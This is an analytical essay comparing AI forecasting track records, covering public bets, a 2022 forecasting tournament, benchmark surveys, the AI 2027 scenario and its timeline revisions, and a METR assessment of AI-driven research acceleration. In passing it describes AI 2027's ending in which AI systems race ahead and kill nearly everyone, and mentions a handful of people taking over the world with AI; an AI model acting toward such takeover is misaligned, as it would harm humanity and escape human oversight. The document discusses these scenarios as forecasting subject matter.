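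The rules were also generous. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten pictures, and a 77% chance of passing three or more of the five prompts. GPT-4o did much better, and Marcus found that it also handled a similar prompt he wrote, for a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a basketball on a frisbee, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the win. The result counts against Vitor's theory that this kind of prompt required a fundamental advance, but it doesn't show that image generators can combine any set of objects correctly.

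### Betting on the economy

Economic growth is a better test of the changes people expect from AI. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Quadrupling output in 20 years requires average growth of 7.2% a year, whereas growth of 3% a year would raise it to only 1.8 times its 2024 level.

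The bet between Karnofsky and Caplan shows the clearest difference in method. Karnofsky bet on something unprecedented, even though he believed his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period. Caplan expected AI to spread over decades, like electricity or the internet. The terms are a little unfair to Karnofsky, because the bet is void if either man dies before it resolves. A catastrophe that halves world output would pay him only if both men survived it.

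In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from recessions, and only humans count as people. The document gives no arguments for either side, so it doesn't show whether they differ in method.

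The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, but only if a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whether or not that growth happens. People may be much richer after such growth and care less about the winnings. If each dollar were then worth half as much to MacAskill's side, they would gain from the bet only if the probability of explosive growth were above 33%.

### What the winner has shown

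The table lists the person who expected more from AI first and gives that person's break-even probability. The two doomsday figures assume a 2% real interest rate, and the others ignore interest.

| Bettors | Event | Break-even probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan | AI ends the world by 2030 | 35% | Open |
| Colbourn and Caplan | The same | 46% | Open |
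| Tomás B. and Barnett's side | Two of seven milestones by 2026 | 50% | Barnett's side conceded in 2023 |
| Helm-Burger and Barnett's side | Two of seven milestones by 2030 | 75% | Barnett's side conceded in 2023 |
| Alexander and Vitor | Three of five pictures by June 2025 | 50% | Alexander won |
| Barnett and Caplan | Five A grades by January 2029 | 50% | Caplan expected to lose |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | World output quadruples or halves by 2044 | 17% | Open |
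| MacAskill's side and Moll's side | 15% growth in a year by the end of 2033 | 20% | Open |

The people who expected more from AI won or are ahead in every bet on test scores and specific abilities. Nobody has yet won a bet on AI's effect on the economy or human survival. The settled bets are also a poor sample, because people bet only when they can find someone who disagrees and a question that both think favours them.

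Caplan wrote on the economics site Econlib that a single bet contains luck as well as insight, but that his record of 21 wins and no losses was almost all signal. How much insight the record reflects depends on how likely he was to win each bet. Someone with a 97% chance of winning each bet would have a 53% chance of winning all 21, while someone with a 90% chance would have an 11% chance. A commenter on his bet with Yudkowsky suggested that Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets.

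Most single results should change a reader's mind only slightly. Suppose MacAskill gives explosive growth a 30% chance and Moll gives it 10% (both figures are invented). If it does not happen, a reader who had trusted them equally should give Moll 56% of the weight, because Moll gave that outcome a probability of 90% and MacAskill gave it 70%. If it does happen, the reader should give MacAskill 75%.

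### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

In May 2022 the LessWrong user Jotto999 complained in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky was taking credit for forecasts nobody could score. Jotto999 said that a forecasting record needs predictions made in advance, with clear outcomes and numerical probabilities, and enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus for slowly moving towards his view of AI in "excruciatingly predictable directions", but had not published a forecast of his own that anyone could compare with theirs. He had also said that later events supported his side of the debate with Hanson more than Hanson's.

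Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo thought he and Yudkowsky were better at forecasting AGI than the typical Metaculus user. But he accepted that neither had much of a record, and that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus instead.

Yudkowsky replied that he had made a forecast. In April, after the Metaculus date for an early form of AGI moved five years closer, he had asked what the date would be in three more years. He said his question implied that the date would move closer again, which it did within a month. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". One commenter pointed out that if the date had not moved, everyone would have forgotten the question. Another said that a forecast this volatile was almost certain to move five years in each direction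 at some point within three years. The community's date for general AI did move that much both ways, from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September, and later back to 2038.

Rob Bensinger defended Yudkowsky, arguing that someone can think one Metaculus estimate is wrong without claiming to be a better forecaster in general. Christiano disagreed, writing in replies to Jotto999 that Yudkowsky had repeatedly said he predicted better than other people and used this to dismiss their arguments. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson overall in 2008, but that some of Yudkowsky's important claims looked bad, especially the idea that a handful of people might take over the world with AI. He was not sure why he and Yudkowsky had found so few bets, but he thought such bets were hazardous because people who choose a bet quickly tend to overlook something, and because critics can hold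 a loss against someone more easily than the winner can boast about a win.

Jotto999 was right that a question on Twitter is not a forecast record. Yudkowsky had declined to put probabilities on dates because he feared they would be worse than his intuitions. That may be sensible, but it leaves other people no way to check those intuitions. One of his defenders also made a fair point, writing that many important questions do not suit precise forecasts and that a model can be correct without giving a date.

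The following month Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should defer to Yudkowsky less. He had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and found Yudkowsky's record worse than he had realised. He later added an account of how he had picked his examples, so that readers could judge whether they were representative or cherry-picked.

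## How superforecasters and AI specialists scored on AI questions

Garfinkel and Jotto999 had to judge Yudkowsky from scattered posts and remarks, because he had never answered a fixed list of questions that others also answered. The organisers of a forecasting tournament write such a list in advance, so nobody can pick favourable examples afterwards. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose founders include Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to human survival. The participants included superforecasters, many of whom start from base rates, and people who study AI and other dangers.

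### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The institute's posts differ on how many belonged to each group. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counted 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions covered in Hadshar's companion post on AI risk. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the others worked on nuclear weapons, disease, climate or extinction risk in general. The experts had all volunteered, so they may not have been typical of their fields.

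Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions within their own group, moved into mixed teams, and read other teams' arguments, revising their forecasts as they went. The institute gave prizes for accuracy and for persuasive written explanations.

Forecasts for dates as late as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. In both groups, the people who predicted these answers best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The institute acknowledged that this might just be because superforecasters belong to a small community and often talk to one another.

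The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of people within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 alive. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. For AGI, the institute asked whether Nick Bostrom would say it existed.

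| Question | Superforecasters' median | AI specialists' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| AGI exists by 2100 | 75% | 87% |
| Arrival of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |

Only five AI specialists answered the AGI question and only nine gave a date for advanced AI, so those figures are unreliable. Far more people answered the questions about risk, on which superforecasters and AI specialists differed widely. Four months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

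The groups disagreed about extinction risk as well as dates. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The specialists' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. It was three times as high when the institute asked them to suppose instead that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

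An inconsistency in the survey is also a reason not to take small probabilities too literally. The median superforecaster gave such a year of growth a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, although the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070.

### Seventy-five years of optimistic predictions

Each team summarised its members' arguments, and many of the arguments for low estimates used past predictions about AI as a reference class. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Another mentioned Ray Kurzweil's failed forecasts. A third said that its members with short timelines were projecting from the past year or two, while the rest took "the long view", pointing to about 75 years of overoptimistic predictions about AI.

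The teams treated about two decades of bad predictions as a 75-year pattern. Luke Muehlhauser's history of the field gives little support for a pattern that long, because the hype had peaked by 1973.

The same sceptics also reasoned about causes, especially when they discussed extinction. They pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them all down. They expected armies to fight back. One team appealed to a base rate for killing nearly everyone, but the team did not name the events it counted in the passage the institute published.

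People who expected AI sooner also used track records. They noted that researchers had recently reached milestones earlier than forecast, and that the Metaculus date for an early form of AGI had moved six years closer that year. One team suggested deferring to Ajeya Cotra and Kurzweil because both had studied the question for a long time, although the sceptics had cited Kurzweil's failed forecasts. Two forecasters on the other side urged their team not to give Yudkowsky's opinion much weight, partly because of his past predictions. Both groups used base rates and causal models, so the tournament was not a contest between the two methods.

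Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, described the tournament's discussions in a post that Scott Alexander quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Many of the superforecasters he met thought recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, when most of the disagreement depended on a few, such as how suddenly AI would pass human level.

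Alexander noticed that the two groups mostly agreed on questions with plenty of past data. Centuries of plagues implied roughly a 20% chance of a severe natural pandemic by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he thought both were reasonable adjustments for better medicine. The two groups disagreed more about engineered diseases, nuclear war and AI, which had no such record.

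He had put the chance that AI would cause extinction at 33%, and wondered whether the tournament should change his mind. He wanted people who distrust vaccines to defer to experts, so it seemed hypocritical to refuse to defer himself. He called this "the Outside View Theory", using the phrase to mean deference, a usage Kokotajlo had asked people to drop two years earlier. But the participants' arguments sounded weak to him in McCluskey's account, and he lowered his estimate only to 20 or 25%.

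### The first 38 results

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of its 172 questions. The total of 172 apparently counts each date in a question separately. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. MATH and MMLU are the tests Matthew Barnett had bet on, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages.

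| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The superforecasters and the AI specialists both expected much slower progress than occurred. The specialists did better on all four questions, though the probability they gave for the Olympiad was only about the same as Paul Christiano's 8%. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but within a year of that forecast, a 2023 leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

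The same advances in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent evidence for the specialists. If they count as one piece of evidence, a reader who had trusted the groups equally would now favour the specialists by between 2 and 4 to 1, which is too little to show that one group had a better method. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios in the last column would give about 65 to 1.

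Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The specialists' advantage disappeared partly because other specialists had overestimated progress in their own fields. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. A general rule that new technologies fall short of their promoters' promises, like the one Bryan Caplan used in his exam bet, would have worked well for hydrogen and carbon capture but badly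 for AI. A forecaster could not have known from the rule alone that AI would be the exception.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median beat trend extrapolation. The institute warned that the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting no change would have been useless for the AI results in the table.

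### A survey that was close on most benchmarks

Other forecasters did much better on AI over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked readers to predict a set of AI measurements for the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people. Most had some experience in AI but were fairly junior. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

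| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
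| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The announcement had also raised the starting score on SWE-Bench to 71.7%, so the SWE-Bench forecast is less impressive than it looks in the table.

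Respondents judged their uncertainty about benchmarks fairly well. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, compared with only 58% for revenue.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Many respondents had not extended the existing trend. They gave causal reasons to expect a low score, arguing that the tasks were hard or that companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest that a model could help with cyberattacks. Epoch AI's reviewer, by contrast, had expected too high a score on FrontierMath. He had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025 because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level.

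Many respondents underestimated revenue because they assumed it would double or triple in a year, as it had before. The survey had also given them an outdated baseline. Tripling the correct baseline of about $6.4 billion would have produced $19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

They were also too sceptical about the danger that OpenAI's models could help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of this risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to someone without expert training.

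People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think they have little to do with AGI. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore did little to show whose timeline was right.

### Forecasts for 2026

The following October, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He found that heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

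Many of his examples came from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, which he joined in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was also well above average, at 23% by the end of 2026. AI reached 53% a year earlier.

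Most panellists expected AI to have a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

The AI Digest respondents had predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Most of the panel, forecasting several months later, expected a lower score even though they had more information and AI had an extra year to improve. Both groups included people who knew the subject well, so expertise alone cannot explain the difference. Most of AI Digest's readers had chosen to follow AI closely and already expected it to advance fast, which happened to be correct.

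Todd blamed two errors for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier rate, so he often chose a number halfway between. He had also thought about scores in the wrong way. Suppose a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who adds two points every six months expects 10% after another year and a half, while someone who keeps doubling expects 32%. Both are extending a trend, but choosing between adding and doubling requires some idea of what drives the scores.

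Todd's review is biased towards finding underestimates because he wrote it before the end of 2026. If AI passes a year-end forecast in July, the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the year is over. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue, for example, may still prove too high. The bias affects how many underestimates he found more than how large they were, and at least one was very large, with a forecast of 32% and an actual score of 94%.

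Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters had correctly expected little visible effect on output and employment by then.

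In the panel's February 2026 survey, the latest available, superforecasters were for once the most optimistic group about AI. The institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July. Even 2028 now looks late, although matching superforecasters is easier than beating them.

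Some groups have changed forecasts that nobody can score yet. According to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), Sentinel, a forecasting group that monitors global catastrophic risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier that month. Forecasters read one another's work, so the second revision is weaker evidence than an independent one would be.

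### Knowledge or method?

Superforecasters, the people most associated with base rates, did worst on AI, but their use of reference classes may not be the reason. They also knew less about AI than the specialists and were more sceptical of it to begin with. None of these exercises randomly assigned people to use base rates, whereas the Good Judgment Project had randomly assigned its training. A superforecaster who had followed machine learning closely might have used the same method and picked a better reference class, such as recent forecasts of benchmark scores.

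The ForecastBench answers support that explanation. On the one AI question about their own field, superforecasters gave the earliest date, presumably without abandoning their usual methods. But this is only one question, and knowing a field does not always help. Christiano had competed in the Mathematical Olympiad and still expected AI to win gold later than it did.

The results count against lowering a forecast because people have been too optimistic about AI before, which is one way to use a reference class. They give more support to extending recent trends, provided the forecaster gets the shape of the curve right. This hardly settles the older argument over inside and outside views, because some people call trend extrapolation an outside view and others call it an inside view. Yudkowsky objected only to extending a trend past the point where machines did the engineering, and no question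 scored so far tests that.

The scores also don't show who was right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risk. The two groups also made nearly the same forecasts for the three language-model tests in 2030, even though the specialists thought extinction was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Alexander (2026) raised a similar problem for AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. These systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he wrote that researchers still need to learn how far that skill carries over to less ordinary ones.

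If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that will be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' forecast over the specialists'. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the specialists gave it 97%, a likelihood ratio of just 1.03 to 1.

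## AI 2027 and its revisions

Tournaments collect answers to separate questions, so a forecaster can give a date for AGI without explaining what leads to it. Daniel Kokotajlo starts by writing a detailed story of how AI will develop, then compares it with events and adjusts his dates. He had asked people to stop saying "outside view" partly because the phrase hid how they reached their conclusions, and his own forecasts show most of the steps in his reasoning.

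### A history written in advance

In August 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a short history of AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote the most plausible detailed account of 2022 he could, assumed it had come true and used it to write 2023, then did the same for each later year.

Each added detail makes a story like this less likely. If every year had a 60% chance of going roughly as Kokotajlo described, given the years before it, all five would have only an 8% chance of doing so. Detailed plans had also made the Christmas shoppers too optimistic. But writing one year at a time forced him to make his expectations consistent with one another and gave other people predictions to check.

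Much of the forecast came true. More than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he described chatbots built from language models, training runs costing $100 million or more, American limits on chip exports, and models that do better by writing out their reasoning. He put the age of the AI assistant in 2026, which is about right. He expected AI to match expert players of the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero had already ranked in the top tenth of an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories by 2026, and nothing on that scale has happened.

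Kokotajlo attached few probabilities to these events, so nobody can score his forecasts and compare the result with a superforecaster's. Still, he had made specific claims in advance, and Jotto999 could not find such claims in Yudkowsky's record.

### From a trend to a feedback loop

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander and the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played companies and governments, and collected comments from over 100 people. The published version follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over its research. It has one ending in which the company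 races ahead and AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which the company slows down and people keep control.

AI 2027 based its date for when AI could replace OpenBrain's programmers largely on a trend in time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In early 2025 the best model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and faster from 2024. In the scenario, the horizon becomes long enough in March 2027 for AI to do all of a leading company's coding.

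From that point the scenario depends on a feedback loop. The team guessed how long human researchers would take to reach each later milestone without AI's help, then divided that time by how much they thought AI would speed up the research.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Years humans alone would need after the previous milestone | Speedup of research once reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | | 5-fold |
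| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 4 | 25-fold |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 19 | 250-fold |
| Superintelligence in every field | December 2027 | 95 | 2,000-fold |

At a constant 25-fold speedup, 19 years of work would take nine months, but in the scenario it takes only about three months because the speedup keeps growing. The figures of 19 and 95 years are judgments about how hard the research would be and don't come from a trend. So the forecast rests mostly on measurement for the period up to March 2027, and mostly on a causal model with guessed inputs after that. Narayanan and Kapoor, who published their comparison with electricity the same month, disputed the later part of the forecast more than the earlier part.

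### A curve that reaches infinity

The main technical criticism concerned the part of AI 2027's forecast based on measurement. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which criticized a version of the time-horizon curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The AI 2027 team had given this version a lot of weight.

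If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. Growing from 15 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 13 doublings.

| Horizon at the start | Months to reach 2,000 hours, steady doubling | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
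|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 | 34 |
| 15 seconds | 85 | 39 |

Starting from an AI with a horizon 60 times shorter delays the result by more than two years with steady doubling, but by about five months on the bending curve. Titotal complained that the date depended far more on the shape of the curve, which the team had chosen, than on METR's measurements. The bending curve also fitted METR's past data poorly, and a graph the team had shared did not show the curve their model used.

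Lifland accepted some of these points and corrected the model, but he defended the shape of its curve. He argued that an AI that can do any task a person can, however long, has no upper limit on its horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point if such an AI ever arrives. He also thought that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

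That is a reasonable argument for a bend, but it doesn't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the date depends on both. By August 2026 the group held a view close to titotal's complaint. It called time horizons a weak basis for forecasts, because nobody knew what horizon would be enough to automate coding, and because people who disagreed about the bend got vastly different dates. Lifland had never relied entirely on the model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder when his own median was 2030.

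### Later, then sooner

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that predicted full automation of coding a few years later than the old one had, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could replace programmers. This lower estimate was consistent with an experiment METR published in July 2025, in which experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

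The group now forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. About three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Part of the change came from new measurements. METR (2026) had enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and horizons were growing faster on the new version. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, based on his favorable impression of Anthropic's new model Claude Opus 4.6 rather than on a trend. With steady doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.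 The AI Futures Project also deferred somewhat to a few researchers at AI companies who expected automation sooner than it did.

The team also graded the scenario itself. By the end of 2025 the quantities it had predicted were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and by August 2026 about 70 to 90% as fast. AI companies' revenue had grown faster than predicted, but AI's contribution to research was well below the prediction, partly because the scenario had started from too high a figure for early 2025. Kokotajlo used the grade to forecast that if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

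This adjustment is a little like what Kahneman wanted from the curriculum committee, since it corrects a plan by how far the plan has already slipped. But its reference class contains only one project, and it assumes that the slippage stays constant. The scenario's later months depend on AI speeding up its own development, so a smaller speedup than predicted would delay everything after it.

### Four and a quarter doublings

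In August 2026 the group preferred a different trend, the speedup that AI gives to programmers. A speedup of 1 means no help at all, so the team subtracted 1 and assumed that the remainder grows exponentially. If the speedup is *u* today, must reach *U*, and the remainder doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the speedup minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The speedup minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028.

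| Inputs | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Speedup of 4 today | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speedup of 1.04 today | 44 | April 2030 |
| Speedup of 32 required | 25 | September 2028 |

The required speedup is the least certain in principle, because no company has an automated coder to measure, yet it moves the date by only a few months. Today's speedup matters most, and people had tried to measure it with little success. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a later METR experiment, as something like a lower bound. METR (2026) had warned in February that this experiment gave an unreliable signal and probably understated the speedup, because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The figure of 4 came from a survey of Anthropic's own staff, and surveys probably overstate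 the speedup. When METR (2026) asked people in the spring how much AI had changed their work, the median answer was that it made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

The doubling time was also a compromise. The answers from Anthropic's staff had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this to three and a half months because Anthropic's latest model had been unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thought growth was slower.

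The group also made separate forecasts from time horizons and from company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and the team admitted that its existing views might have influenced such choices without anyone noticing. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if different people had chosen the inputs.

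### METR's visit to Anthropic

Three months later METR published the best evidence so far on whether AI was speeding up AI research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. It estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

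The interval covers only statistical error. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

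METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

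The public scores can also be interpreted in other ways. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to the reasoning models that companies had introduced from 2024. Human researchers could have made that change of method without much help from AI. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fitted a sudden jump when Anthropic built its Mythos model, followed by progress about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast as before, but added that the whole pattern might be noise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that the public models alone could look like a single jump, but thought the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models ruled that out.

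### A surprise for the model

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings implied AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Taking 80% of the extra progress in METR's figure of 1.9 gives the same number. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI did not speed up progress this much until five months later. In the team's August forecasts, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

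The size of the surprise depends on which of METR's figures one uses. If the true acceleration was 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution was about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so by that estimate events were only slightly ahead of at least one well-informed forecaster's prediction.

All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they meant an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual work before 2028. They used several methods to arrive at the 2027 estimate.

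| What the authors extended or modelled | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| The speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speedup from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 | February 2027 |

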